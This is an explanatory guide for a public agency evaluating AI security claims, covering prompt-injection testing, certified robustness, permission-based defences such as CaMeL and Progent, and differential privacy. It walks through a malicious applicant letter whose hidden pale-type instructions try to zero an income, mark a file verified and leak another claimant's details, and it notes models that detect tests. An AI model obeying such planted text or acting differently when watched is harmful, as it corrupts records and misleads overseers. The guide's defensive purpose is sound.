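| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 / 15 | 3.1% / 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, outside protections off | 150 / 320 | 13% / 34% |

The table can't rank all the models because the tests differ, although the GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 figures come from one comparison. The setting matters as much as the model. Attacks often succeeded against Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface, but all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. The agency therefore needs a test of the assistant it is buying, connected to case files as it will be in use.

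### Signs of a weak report

Several faults are visible without any technical knowledge.

- The testers used only fixed attacks, or sent only one message each. Cisco tested 15 commercial models both ways, as SC Media reported in *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed 2.7% of the time against single messages and 24.7% against longer conversations. The ranking of the models also changed between the two.
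- The report gives a percentage but not the counts, the attempts per target or the tools the testers used. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading AI developers and found only one result with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator.
- The vendor chose the testers, limited what they could try or could block their findings. Better statistics don't cure this conflict of interest, which is why Kaur recommends independent evaluators who also judge whether the test was well designed.
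- The testers examined an older version. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's disclosure in November 2026 that it had adjusted its new models after observing "regressions in jailbreak resistance". Newer is not always safer.
- The result belongs to a different product. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* relays Anthropic's finding that attacks on its browser agents failed in all 129 test scenarios. Another company's assistant could use the same model without Anthropic's safeguards. Even for Anthropic's product, 129 clean scenarios drawn at random would support only a limit of about 2.3% at 95% confidence.

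### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a capable, independent team attacks the current version of the assistant for a month and fails. The agency can't enter the team's letters into the formula from the sampling test, which needed 2,995 letters without a failure. Kaur points out that when an expert adapts each attempt to the last, a hundred attempts make up one trial. A second trial requires different people who start over and share nothing with the first team.

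One trial can still be strong evidence if the team usually breaks unacceptable systems and rarely breaks acceptable ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team has a 90% chance of breaking an unacceptable system and a 10% chance of breaking an acceptable one. The team is then nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable system as against an unacceptable one (90% versus 10%). If the agency initially thought the assistant was equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable, it should be 90% confident that the assistant is acceptable after the team fails, and about 99% confident after a second independent team fails. But if the team also breaks 85% of acceptable systems, its failure raises the agency's confidence only to 60%.

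These rates are invented, and few test reports contain real ones. To estimate the first, Kaur recommends having the testers attack a positive control, a system with a known weakness, in the same way. The agency could ask the vendor for a copy of the assistant with its defences removed, and not tell the testers which copy is which. If the team can't break the undefended copy, its failure to break the defended one is weak evidence of security. Estimating how often the team breaks acceptable systems is harder. The calculation also fails if the model behaves better when it detects a test, and Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting tests than its predecessor.

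*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) is a good example of a favourable result reported honestly. The researchers attacked a defence that works outside the language model, and their adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. They warned that they had tried a single weak attack on one weak model, and that the low figure might reflect the attack as much as the defence.

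Even the best attack test gives only a lower bound on failures. The agency should still buy such tests, because they cover parts of the system that no proof does. Testers who post real letters exercise the scanner, the text-recognition software, the language model and the assistant's permissions over case files all at once. When an attack succeeds, the vendor has a specific fault to fix, and the agency learns which permissions to take away. Nasr and colleagues say the filters they broke in *The Attacker Moves Second* can still stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

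## Asking for a proof of robustness

For image classifiers, a vendor can sometimes go beyond attack tests and offer certified robustness, a proof that the model gives the same answer for a given image and every altered version of it in a stated set. The set usually contains every image within some distance of the original, and the certified radius is the largest distance the proof covers.

A buyer has to know how the vendor measured that distance. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel, each from 0 to 255 grey levels. Under the maximum norm, written ℓ∞, the distance between two images is the largest change to any one number. Under the Euclidean norm, ℓ2, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker limited to a fixed ℓ2 distance can make tiny changes across the whole image or large changes in one small area.

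### Pushing a whole set of images through a network

Verification software proves a property for every input in a set at once, and a toy network is enough to show how. Its only input, x, is the attacker's change to one pixel, which can be anything from −1 to 1. Two units compute

u = max(0, x) and v = max(0, −x)

and the network labels the document forged if the margin m = 1.5 − u − v is above zero. The document is in fact a forgery, so the attacker wants an x that pushes m to zero or below.

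The software first bounds each unit. Both u and v lie between 0 and 1, so m lies between −0.5 and 1.5. These bounds don't settle whether m is always positive, because they allow u and v to both equal 1, which never happens. The software then splits the problem into two cases. If x is 0 or more, v is 0 and m is at least 0.5. If x is below 0, u is 0 and m is again at least 0.5. The margin is positive in both cases, which proves that the label holds for every possible x without testing individual values.

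Real networks have thousands of such units or more. If the bounds leave k of them undecided, the software may have to check up to 2^k cases. The strongest tools bound each unit with sloped lines instead of fixed limits, which preserves some of the relationship between units. They split into cases only where the bounds don't settle the answer. They also run attacks, since one input that flips the label disproves the property. The software stops when it finds a proof or a counterexample, or when it runs out of time. If it runs out of time, the buyer doesn't learn whether the network is robust at that input.

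### How far verification has got

Researchers compare these tools in an annual contest. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the main track tested 13 tools on 3,373 problems, each made up of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, came second with 3,108. The main track now has 24 sets of problems, up from 16 a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

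A vendor could easily misuse the 94%, which is the share of problems that the tool settled. In 1,182 of its 3,164 answers, the tool found a counterexample, which means that the property was false. The mix of problems also makes the tools look better than they are. The networks ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million, but 1,080 of the problems, nearly a third, were about sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights each.

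The contest's image classifiers are a better guide to what the agency can expect. One set of 60 problems used six networks that researchers had trained to make proofs easier, and the organisers deliberately included hard cases. The best tool settled 38 of the 60. In a wider trial of the same networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 images, and on 14% for the worst network. The contest included only two vision transformers, a design behind many current image models, and both were very small. They had two or three layers, fewer than 80,000 weights and about 60% accuracy on a ten-category task, and the property to be proved allowed each number in the image to change by only one grey level.

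A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so one mistake cancels fifteen successes. The organisers need a heavy penalty because they usually don't know the right answers. If one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, they can run the counterexample to check which tool is right. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof can go unnoticed, so two of the problem sets contain hidden counterexamples or have answers known in advance. The fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked the required counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one.

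Rounding causes a subtler problem, because many verification methods treat a network's arithmetic as exact, while computers round every result. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples slightly outside the permitted inputs, so one tool could earn points for proving a property and another for refuting it. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to meet the limits exactly and reran every counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but its answer could not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also rounds, so borderline cases still depend on the software. The agency should expect the same difficulty if its vendor proves a property of one model file and then runs a compressed version on different hardware.

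### Turning a vote into a radius

Randomised smoothing doesn't look inside the network, so it works with almost any classifier, but it carries a small chance of error. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, describe the standard procedure. For each document, the software does the following:

1. It makes a small batch of copies, adds random noise to every number in each copy, and notes the classifier's most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
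2. It classifies a much larger batch of noisy copies and counts how often that answer comes up.
3. It calculates p, a lower confidence bound on the answer's share of the vote.
4. If p is one half or less, it abstains. Otherwise it returns the answer with a certified radius of R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it, so Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28 because 90% of the curve lies below 1.28. The formula works because an attacker who moves the image a distance d only shifts the centre of the noise, and the shifted noise still overlaps heavily with the original. In the worst case, the winning answer's share falls from p to

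Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

The answer keeps its majority as long as this is above one half. Since Φ(0) is one half, d must be less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p), which is R.

Suppose the vendor rescales the image's pixel values to between 0 and 1, sets σ to 0.5 and obtains p = 0.90 for one document. Then R = 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. To establish p = 0.90 with 99.9% confidence, about 929 of 1,000 noisy copies must agree, or about 90,300 of 100,000.

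### What a radius of 0.64 covers on a passport

If the attacker spreads a budget of 0.64 evenly over all 150,528 numbers, each can change by 0.64/√150,528, or about 0.0017, which is 0.42 of a grey level. Image files usually store whole grey levels, so in practice the attacker could change about 18% of the numbers by one level each. If the attacker uses the whole budget on a single number, it can change by 64% of its range. If the attacker spreads the budget evenly over a square patch of 20 by 20 pixels, less than 1% of the image, each number in the patch could change by less than five levels.

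The proof therefore covers the faintest speckle on a forged passport, but not an ordinary forgery. Suppose the portrait takes up 60 by 80 pixels, and a forger replaces it with a face that typically differs by 50 levels per number. The distance is then about 23.5, or 37 times the radius. Shifting the scan sideways by one pixel can also exceed the radius, even though a caseworker would see the same document. The distance is measured on the image that reaches the classifier, after other software has cropped and shrunk the scan, so the vendor can't translate it directly into a change on paper.

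Within those limits, a proof gives the agency an upper bound on successful attacks, which attack tests can't provide. Suppose the vendor draws 1,000 forgeries at random from the agency's test collection, and the classifier labels 970 of them as forged with a radius of at least 0.64. Leaving aside the small chance of sampling error, no attacker who stays within that radius could get more than 30 of the 1,000 accepted, even with a method nobody has invented yet. The classifier would pass the agency's existing rule, which allows 38 failures in 1,000. The agency could then be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of forgeries like these are vulnerable to a change within that radius.

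### The price in computing and accuracy

Running the model on all those noisy copies takes computing time. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use 2,000 runs per image, 50 to choose the answer and 1,950 to certify it. At that rate, the agency's 2,000 documents a day would need 4 million runs. Larger radii need more copies. With σ at 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, even if every copy agrees, 1,000 copies support a radius of at most 1.23 and 100,000 support at most about 1.9. Lin and colleagues measured 123.5 seconds per image for 100,000 copies on a data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, the agency would need almost three such processors running day and night.

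The noise level also involves a trade-off, because more noise allows larger radii but hides details that the classifier needs. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) use a second smoothed model to choose the noise level for each image. They prove that the certificate is valid as long as the chosen level is constant throughout the certified region. The second model increases computation by about 60%. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the method raised certified accuracy by 16% to 20% relative to earlier methods of this kind, at radii from 0.5 to 1.

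Some methods that need less computation give a weaker guarantee. Zargarbashi and colleagues tune a quick check on a few hundred unlabelled images, which cuts the number of runs from 2,000 to 51. They guarantee that, on average, at most 5% of all inputs pass the check even though an attacker has changed the answer. They suggest using it for monitoring, or for deciding when to run the full certificate. An average over all documents would be nearly worthless to the agency, because only 20 of its 2,000 daily documents are forgeries, and the 5% allowance, or 100 documents, could include all of them. The agency would need a separate guarantee for forgeries alone.

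Lin and colleagues cut the time to 10.8 seconds per image by running the model once, approximating how noise would affect its output, and drawing the 100,000 samples from the approximation. They prove that the approximation improves as the noise has less effect on the output, but they don't reduce the radius to account for the remaining error. On CIFAR-10, with models trained without noise, standard smoothing achieved a certified accuracy of 0.8% at radius 0.5, while they reported 81.1% for their method and presented the gap as an advantage. The two figures should be similar if the approximation is close to the smoothed model, so the gap is a reason to worry about the error, and the agency shouldn't accept these radii as guarantees.

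Another approach avoids sampling by building a network whose output cannot change faster than its input. A two-class classifier picks its answer by the sign of a score f(x). If K is an upper limit on how fast the score can change with distance, the certified radius is |f(x)|/K. The limits for individual layers multiply, so if the limit for each of 32 layers is 10% too high, K is 21 times too high and the radius is 21 times too small. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building layers mostly from operations that preserve distances exactly, and its training method scales to two billion weights.

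They tested LipNeXt on ImageNet, a large set of photographs that the model sorts into 1,000 categories. Without any attack, it labelled 57.0% of the images correctly, and 41.2% were both correct and certified at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. The table compares this with Zargarbashi and colleagues' results for a much smaller model on ImageNet at the same radius.

| Method | Correct and certified | Model runs per image | Guarantee |
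|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | 56.1% | 2,000 | Each image, with a small chance of sampling error |
| Quick check tuned on smoothing | 48.5% | 51 | At most 5% wrong approvals, averaged over all inputs |
| LipNeXt, two billion weights | 41.2% | 1 | Each image, with no sampling error |

A radius of 0.14, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, allows each colour value to change by less than a tenth of a grey level. Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for a radius of 1. It labelled only 41.0% of images correctly without an attack, and 22.4% were both correct and certified. Networks trained to be easier to verify also lose accuracy when they are trained for larger changes. The best one in VNN-COMP's hard set labelled 85% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when trained to withstand changes of two grey levels, but only 58% when trained for eight.

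Those are harder tasks than telling forged documents from genuine ones, so the agency can't predict its own loss from them. But even a small loss would matter. If certified training made the classifier miss an extra 10% of forgeries, two more would get through every day, and the agency would gain protection against a technique that most forgers may never use.

### Why a certified answer can still be wrong

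Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, because a certificate measures the distance from the image the model receives to the nearest image that gets a different label. It does not show whether the label is right or whether someone has already altered the image. A model that called every document genuine would get a certificate for every forgery. The smoothed model in the table also certified wrong labels. It certified 70.1% of images, but only 56.1% were both certified and correct, so one certificate in five was for a wrong label.

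Zargarbashi and colleagues explain how certificates work in use, which answers part of this argument, although they were not replying to it. Suppose a forger adds speckle to a forged passport, and the classifier labels the result genuine with a radius of 0.64. If the speckle's size is below 0.64, the forgery without speckle lies inside the certified region, so the classifier would have called that genuine too. An attacker who gets a certified wrong answer must therefore have made a change larger than the radius, or found a document that the model already got wrong. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label cannot change within the certified distance, but they go too far when they write that only the absence of a certificate gives reliable information. A certificate does rule out changes smaller than the radius as the cause of the answer.

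It is still disputed whether real attackers make only small changes, and a forger has little reason to. Researchers often consider only changes that people can't see, but staff may never look at a document that the classifier accepts. The attacker can also choose a different kind of change. Cullen and colleagues show that a certificate in one norm may cover much less in another. In the agency's example, their formula converts an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 into the same 0.42 of a grey level under ℓ∞. A slight rotation of the image usually falls outside both radii.

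Cullen and colleagues also answer the objection that some protection is better than none. They argue that buyers who hear the word "guarantee" may stop investing in other defences, which would turn certificates into "security theater". They present no evidence that buyers do this, and the agency can reduce the risk by stating in the claim which changes the certificate covers. Their more practical warning is that attackers can use a certified radius to work out where to search for an input that changes the label, so they recommend showing the radius only to trusted people.

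The agency also needs a policy for abstentions. In the smoothing test, about 30% of images had no certificate at a radius of 0.14. At that rate, the agency would have to check about 600 documents a day by hand. If it accepted them by default, a forger could get a fake accepted just by making the classifier abstain.

The letter assistant can't get comparable protection. Zargarbashi and colleagues applied smoothing to a model that sorts news stories into four topics. They could certify 89.3% of the texts against one inserted word or word fragment, but only 14.6% against five. An instruction to record someone's income as zero needs more than five, and the assistant's job is much harder to specify than choosing one of four topics.

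### Questions to ask of any certificate

- **Which changes does it cover?** The vendor should give the norm and radius, and show several of the agency's own documents altered right up to that limit. Staff can then judge whether a forger would need to go further.
- **Is it a proof?** VNN-COMP's SobolBox can report that a property holds after a search finds no violation, and its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". Another entrant, NNV, uses a method with only probabilistic guarantees for some large networks.
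- **What share of forgeries did the classifier both label correctly and certify?** Timeouts and abstentions should count as failures, and the vendor should report results for genuine documents separately.
- **Do all the figures come from the same model?** Since Hu and colleagues trained one model for each radius, nobody could combine the accuracy of one with the radius of the other.
- **Does the certificate apply to the delivered version?** Each retraining changes the weights, so the vendor needs new proofs. The vendor should also state the hardware, the precision of the arithmetic and any compression.
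- **Can someone else check it?** An outsider can rerun smoothing with fresh noise. For verification, the VNN-COMP organisers hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that other software can check.
- **Will the system certify every document in use, or did the vendor certify only a test set?** Certifying each document costs far more, but a test set gives the agency only a statistical claim about forgeries similar to those in the set.

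## Limiting what a deceived assistant can do

No vendor can prove that the letter assistant will ignore every hidden instruction. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* explains why by comparing the problem to attacks on databases. Attackers used to break into databases by typing commands into web forms. Programmers stopped them by fixing the structure of each command before inserting the user's text, so that the database could not run a surname as a command. That fix relies on the strict grammar of database commands, which ordinary language lacks, so nobody can separate the agency's request from the applicant's letter in the same way.

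The alternative is to assume that some letters will deceive the model, and to limit the damage. The model can only propose an action, and ordinary software between the model and the case files applies fixed rules to decide whether to run it. Security engineers have worked this way since the 1970s. They call the checking software a reference monitor. They also follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving each program only the permissions its task needs, and security standards adopt it too. The 12 defences that broke under adaptive attack in *The Attacker Moves Second* all acted on the model or on the text it read.

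### Which decisions belong to the applicant

The agency claims that the assistant does not change a case file because of instructions in a letter. Read literally, that rule would forbid an honest change of address. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, draw a better boundary by counting outside content as an attack when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. An applicant decides where she lives. She can report her income, but the agency decides what to record. She has no say over whether her file counts as verified, or over anyone else's file.

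Suppose that ordinary software matches each letter to one case file before any model reads it. The agency's permission table could then look like this:

| Action | Runs automatically if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Open or change any file except the matched one | Never | Block |
| Read the matched file | Always | – |
| Add a label or note to the matched file | The software marks it "from letter, unverified" | Block |
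| Change the recorded income | The figure comes from tax records | Ask a caseworker |
| Change the address or telephone number | Never | Ask a caseworker |
| Send a reply | It is a standard text, filled in from the matched file and sent to the address held before the letter arrived | Block |
| Change bank details or mark the file as verified | Never | Block |
| Anything else | Never | Block |

The last row is the default. The software in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also blocks by default any action that no rule permits.

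### One malicious letter, step by step

Suppose an applicant reports a change of address to an assistant that follows CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design described in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026). In pale type, she adds instructions to record her income as zero, mark her file as verified and copy another claimant's details into the reply.

1. The agency's software sets the task, which is to extract any new address, telephone number or income and propose the matching changes. A first language model sees only this request and writes a short program to carry it out. It never reads the letter, so the letter cannot add steps to the program.
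2. A second model reads the letter and fills in the values that the program asks for. It cannot open files or take any other action. Assume the pale type deceives it completely. It returns the new address and an income of zero, but the program has no place for a "verified" mark or for another claimant's details.
3. The software running the program labels each value with its origin and with who may read it. Both values carry the label "letter". In Nikolaou and colleagues' version, a value calculated from several others takes the label of the least trusted one.
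4. The program proposes two changes, and the software checks each against the table. The income figure came from the letter instead of tax records, so the software asks a caseworker. It also asks about the address.
5. The caseworker sees the current income of £1,150 a month, the proposed zero and the source of the new figure. She rejects that change and approves the address.

In Progent, by contrast, one model both reads the letter and proposes actions. Once deceived, that model might well try to open another claimant's file. No rule would permit this, so the software would block it and return an error message, and the model could carry on with the address. Progent's rules cover an action's name and values but not where the values came from, so the agency would have to send every income change to a caseworker.

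Progent normally has a language model write the rules for each task and revise them as the work proceeds. A separate program uses logic to check whether the revised rules permit anything the old ones did not. Revisions that permit nothing new take effect automatically, and someone has to approve any others. The agency's letters call for the same few actions every day, so the agency could write its table by hand and keep it fixed.

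CaMeL and Progent check each action as it comes up. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it runs, which suits rules about the order of actions. The agency could require, for example, that no reply goes out until a caseworker has decided on every proposed change.

### The guarantee and its limits

If every route to the case files passes through the checking software, and that software applies the table correctly, forbidden actions will not run, whatever the letter contains or the model proposes. Even a thoroughly deceived assistant cannot change bank details or open another claimant's file. Shi and colleagues prove a related property for Progent, that the set of permitted actions can shrink but cannot grow without approval.

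The guarantee does not make the permitted actions correct. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent settles a dispute over damaged goods. The order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence cites a false policy that adds a $175 repair allowance. The agent's job requires it to issue a refund, so an attacker only needs to change the amount. At the agency, an applicant might write that new guidance excludes overtime from income. If a caseworker accepts the resulting figure, the record will be wrong even though the system followed its rules.

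Rules about actions also don't cover bad advice. The assistant is allowed to add notes, so a deceived model could write that an employer had confirmed the applicant's income by telephone. The label "unverified" warns the caseworker but doesn't correct the note. Shi and colleagues exclude harm done purely through text, as do CaMeL's designers, who also showed that information can leak indirectly, for instance through whether a later step takes place.

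### Costs and results in published tests

Both systems reportedly caused modest losses of ordinary work. On AgentDojo, a simulated set of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, Shi and colleagues reported that Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second test from 70.3% to 3.9%, even though they approved every widening of the rules automatically. Most of the remaining failures on the second test involved harmful tools with names and descriptions similar to those of honest ones, and hand-written rules brought the rate to zero. CaMeL reportedly completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. With CaMeL, the models read 2.82 times as much text and wrote 2.73 times as much.

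Other researchers found larger losses. The table combines results from *AutoDojo* (Zhang and colleagues) and *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). It shows the share of tasks completed without an attack, and ranges show the spread across models.

| Test | Defence | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoDojo*: attacks revised against each defence | None | 63–90% | 2–52% |
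| | Progent | 58–79% | 0.5–8% |
| | CaMeL | 26–53% | 0–2% |
| Li and colleagues: open-ended tasks, fixed attacks | None | 10–60% | 12–38% |
| | Progent | 3–25% | 0–2% |
| | CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues: attacks on a value or choice within the task | None | 95% | 17% |
| | Progent | 75% | 15% |
| | CaMeL | 13% | 1% |

CaMeL's zero in the open-ended test is not evidence of security, because an assistant that completes no tasks can do little harm. Li and colleagues designed every task so that the agent had to change its plan after reading something, such as a page telling it to log in first, but CaMeL fixes its program in advance. The tasks also took about seven steps and offered 33 tools, twice as many steps and well over one and a half times as many tools as in AgentDojo. With so many tools, Progent's rule-writing model blocked nearly all the useful ones.

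The agency's assistant should lose less, since it needs only a few tools and follows the same steps for every letter. The wording of the request also matters. In *AutoDojo*, attacks on one model with no defence succeeded 79% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the document, and 32% when the user specified everything. The 79% figure comes from only 24 cases, but the gap is a good reason not to tell the assistant just to "deal with this letter".

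### The adaptive test of June 2026

Most early results for these designs came from fixed lists of attacks, so *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* (June 2026) set out a protocol that uses adaptive attacks. The protocol has testers report how often attacks succeed, the share of ordinary work the system still completes, how often it asks a person, and the extra computing it needs.

The researchers first ran the protocol on Progent, using a small open-weight model and a sample of banking, messaging and office tasks. They repeated the whole study three times. Progent cut the standard attack's success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. The adaptive attack presented the harmful action as already authorised, to get the model revising Progent's rules to permit it, but it did no better than the standard attack. The researchers suspect that its softer wording made the agent less likely to obey. The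 office tasks added little evidence, because the model ignored the attacks there even without a defence.

In this test, Progent reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. The system also called the language model about 15 times as often, mostly to write and update rules. A fixed table would avoid most of those calls. The researchers did not report the number of requests to people, although that figure is part of their protocol.

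They proposed, as the next experiment, an attack that uses only permitted actions. Zhang and colleagues published such attacks in November, and Progent reduced their success rate only from 17.0% to 15.4%. With two of the five models, Progent blocked 8 of the 116 harmful actions that the agent attempted. Zhang and colleagues recommend accepting each important value only from a source with the authority to set it, as the agency's table does for income.

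### The person who approves

Every "ask a caseworker" in the table moves part of the risk to a person. If one letter in ten asks for a change that needs approval, the agency would have 2,500 decisions a day, which at one minute each would occupy about six full-time caseworkers. If a tired caseworker wrongly approves one malicious request in 50, the agency would stay below its limit of 1 in 1,000 only if fewer than 5% of attack letters reached the approval screen.

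Research on software agents suggests that careless approval is common. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval by software practitioners may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a single raw command. A caseworker approving a change needs to see the old value, the new value and the source.

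Asking for approval less often helps only if the assistant still asks about important actions. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that a set of generic rules raised an alarm on 29.3% of harmless runs, and concluded that such rules could sort cases for review but not decide them. Rules can also miss actions they should catch. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated a policy that asked for approval of large payments. Splitting a payment into small pieces always got past it until the researchers set a limit on the total. The agency could likewise limit the number of changes to one file in a month.

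### What the agency should request

- The complete policy, in the form the software runs and in plain language, with a record of who can change it.
- The default for anything the policy does not mention, including a value whose origin label is missing. In FIDES, another design that tracks origins, a forgotten label makes the value count as trusted.
- A list of every tool the assistant can use and what each can change. Shi and colleagues note that one way of installing Progent leaves tools built into the agent unchecked.
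- Tests of the checking software that assume a fully deceived model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) did this by inserting the attacker's action directly into the agent's sequence of actions. Eighteen attacks still succeeded, four of them because the policy lacked a rule about a combination of actions. Most of the agency's rules depend only on the tool, the file and the origin of the value. With seven tools, two possibilities for the file (matched or not) and four origins (letter, case file, tax records or unknown), testers can try all 56 combinations. The rule for replies needs further tests.
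- The share of honest letters the assistant handles correctly, with the rules switched on and off.
- The number of approval requests per 1,000 honest letters, and the share of malicious requests that staff approve when testers mix them in. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) offers a design to copy, in which 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 proposed actions on one of four versions of the screen.

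## Asking for a privacy guarantee

The permission table protects the agency's case files but not the 200,000 applicants whose documents trained the classifier. The man with a scan of his former wife's identity card can still use membership inference to guess whether she applied. By training the model with differential privacy, the vendor can limit what he learns and prove that the limit holds for every applicant.

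### What differential privacy promises

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006. The US Census Bureau adopted it for the 2020 census, as *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) describes, and the same definition applies to training a model. A training process M satisfies it if, for any two training sets D₁ and D₂ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set S of possible results,

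Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

Pr stands for probability and e is about 2.718. The inequality must also hold with D₁ and D₂ swapped. Epsilon (ε) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result, so a smaller epsilon means stronger privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails.

Suppose the man will conclude that his former wife applied if the classifier's confidence on her card exceeds 90%. If training without her documents produces a model that confident 1% of the time, then at an epsilon of 1, training with them produces one at most 2.7% of the time, plus δ. The same limit applies to any other test he runs on the model, whatever he already knows about her.

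Differential privacy does not stop people from drawing general conclusions. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of statistics showing that most people named Joe enjoy pumpkin spice lattes. Anyone could then guess that a particular Joe does, but the guess would be just as good if he had never contributed his data.

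### Delta and the unit of privacy

δ has to be small because, as Near and Darais explain, a program that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's whole record can satisfy the definition if δ is slightly above 1/n. For the agency, 1/n is 0.000005. Vendors often report a δ of 0.00001, which would allow a program to publish the records of two random applicants. Near and Darais consider 0.00001 reasonable in most cases, but only for guarantees converted from variants of the definition that rule out this kind of failure. The agency can avoid the problem by requiring a δ of at most one in 100 million, which is 500 times smaller than 1/n.

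A vendor also has to state the unit of privacy, which is what D₁ and D₂ differ by, such as one record, one person or one household. Near and Darais think this choice is in many ways more important than epsilon. Suppose the vendor offers an epsilon of 2 per scan, but one applicant has four scans in the training set. The privacy losses can add up, so the guarantee for her is only an epsilon of 8, with a larger δ.

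To protect the whole person, the vendor can cap the number of scans per applicant and treat them as one block, which requires more noise for the same epsilon. For joint claims, the vendor may need to protect the whole household, because any member's card could reveal that the family applied.

### How private training works

Private training modifies the ordinary procedure as follows.

1. The software draws a random batch, including each applicant with the same small probability, such as 1%. Applicants outside the batch have no effect on that step, and an attacker does not know who was in it.
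2. For each applicant in the batch, the software computes the gradient g, a list of the rates at which the error on that applicant's documents changes with each weight. If the length of the list, ‖g‖, exceeds a fixed limit C, the software multiplies every entry by C/‖g‖, which shrinks the length to C. This is called clipping.
3. The software adds up the clipped gradients, adds random bell-curve noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total, and divides by the expected batch size B. The weights then move by the usual rule: w_new = w_old − η × (sum of clipped gradients + noise) / B.
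4. A program called a privacy accountant calculates the total epsilon over all the steps.

Clipping limits how much one applicant can change the total, and the noise hides a change of that size. Without clipping, one very unusual document could produce a gradient too large for the noise to hide.

The simplest accounting adds up the epsilons, so ten analyses at 0.1 have a total epsilon of 1. Training can take 100,000 steps, and with simple addition, a total of 2 would allow each step an epsilon of only 0.00002. Privacy accountants compute tighter bounds on the total, so training needs much less noise for the same total epsilon.

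### What epsilon allows an attacker to learn

Suppose an attacker starts out believing, with probability p, that someone is in the training data. Differential privacy lets the model multiply the odds by at most e^ε, so the attacker's certainty can rise to at most

p × e^ε / (p × e^ε + 1 − p)

An attacker who checks many people also cares about false alarms, meaning people wrongly identified as being in the data. The detection rate is the share of people in the data whom the attacker correctly identifies. The definition caps it at e^ε times the false alarm rate, plus δ. The table leaves out δ, which is negligible if it is as small as the agency requires.

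| Epsilon | e^ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 10% | Highest detection rate at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% | 0.74% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 69% | 2.0% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 99.97% |

At an epsilon of 8 and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, e^ε times the false alarm rate is nearly 300%, so it doesn't limit the detection rate. The swapped inequality does limit it, but only to 99.97%.

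Suppose a blackmailer has scans of 10,000 identity cards, and 1,000 of them belong to applicants in the agency's training set. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, he wrongly accuses about nine of the other 9,000 people. With an epsilon of 1, he can correctly identify at most about three applicants, so most of his accusations are wrong. With an epsilon of 3, he could identify up to about 20, and with an epsilon of 8, the guarantee would still be met if he identified almost all 1,000.

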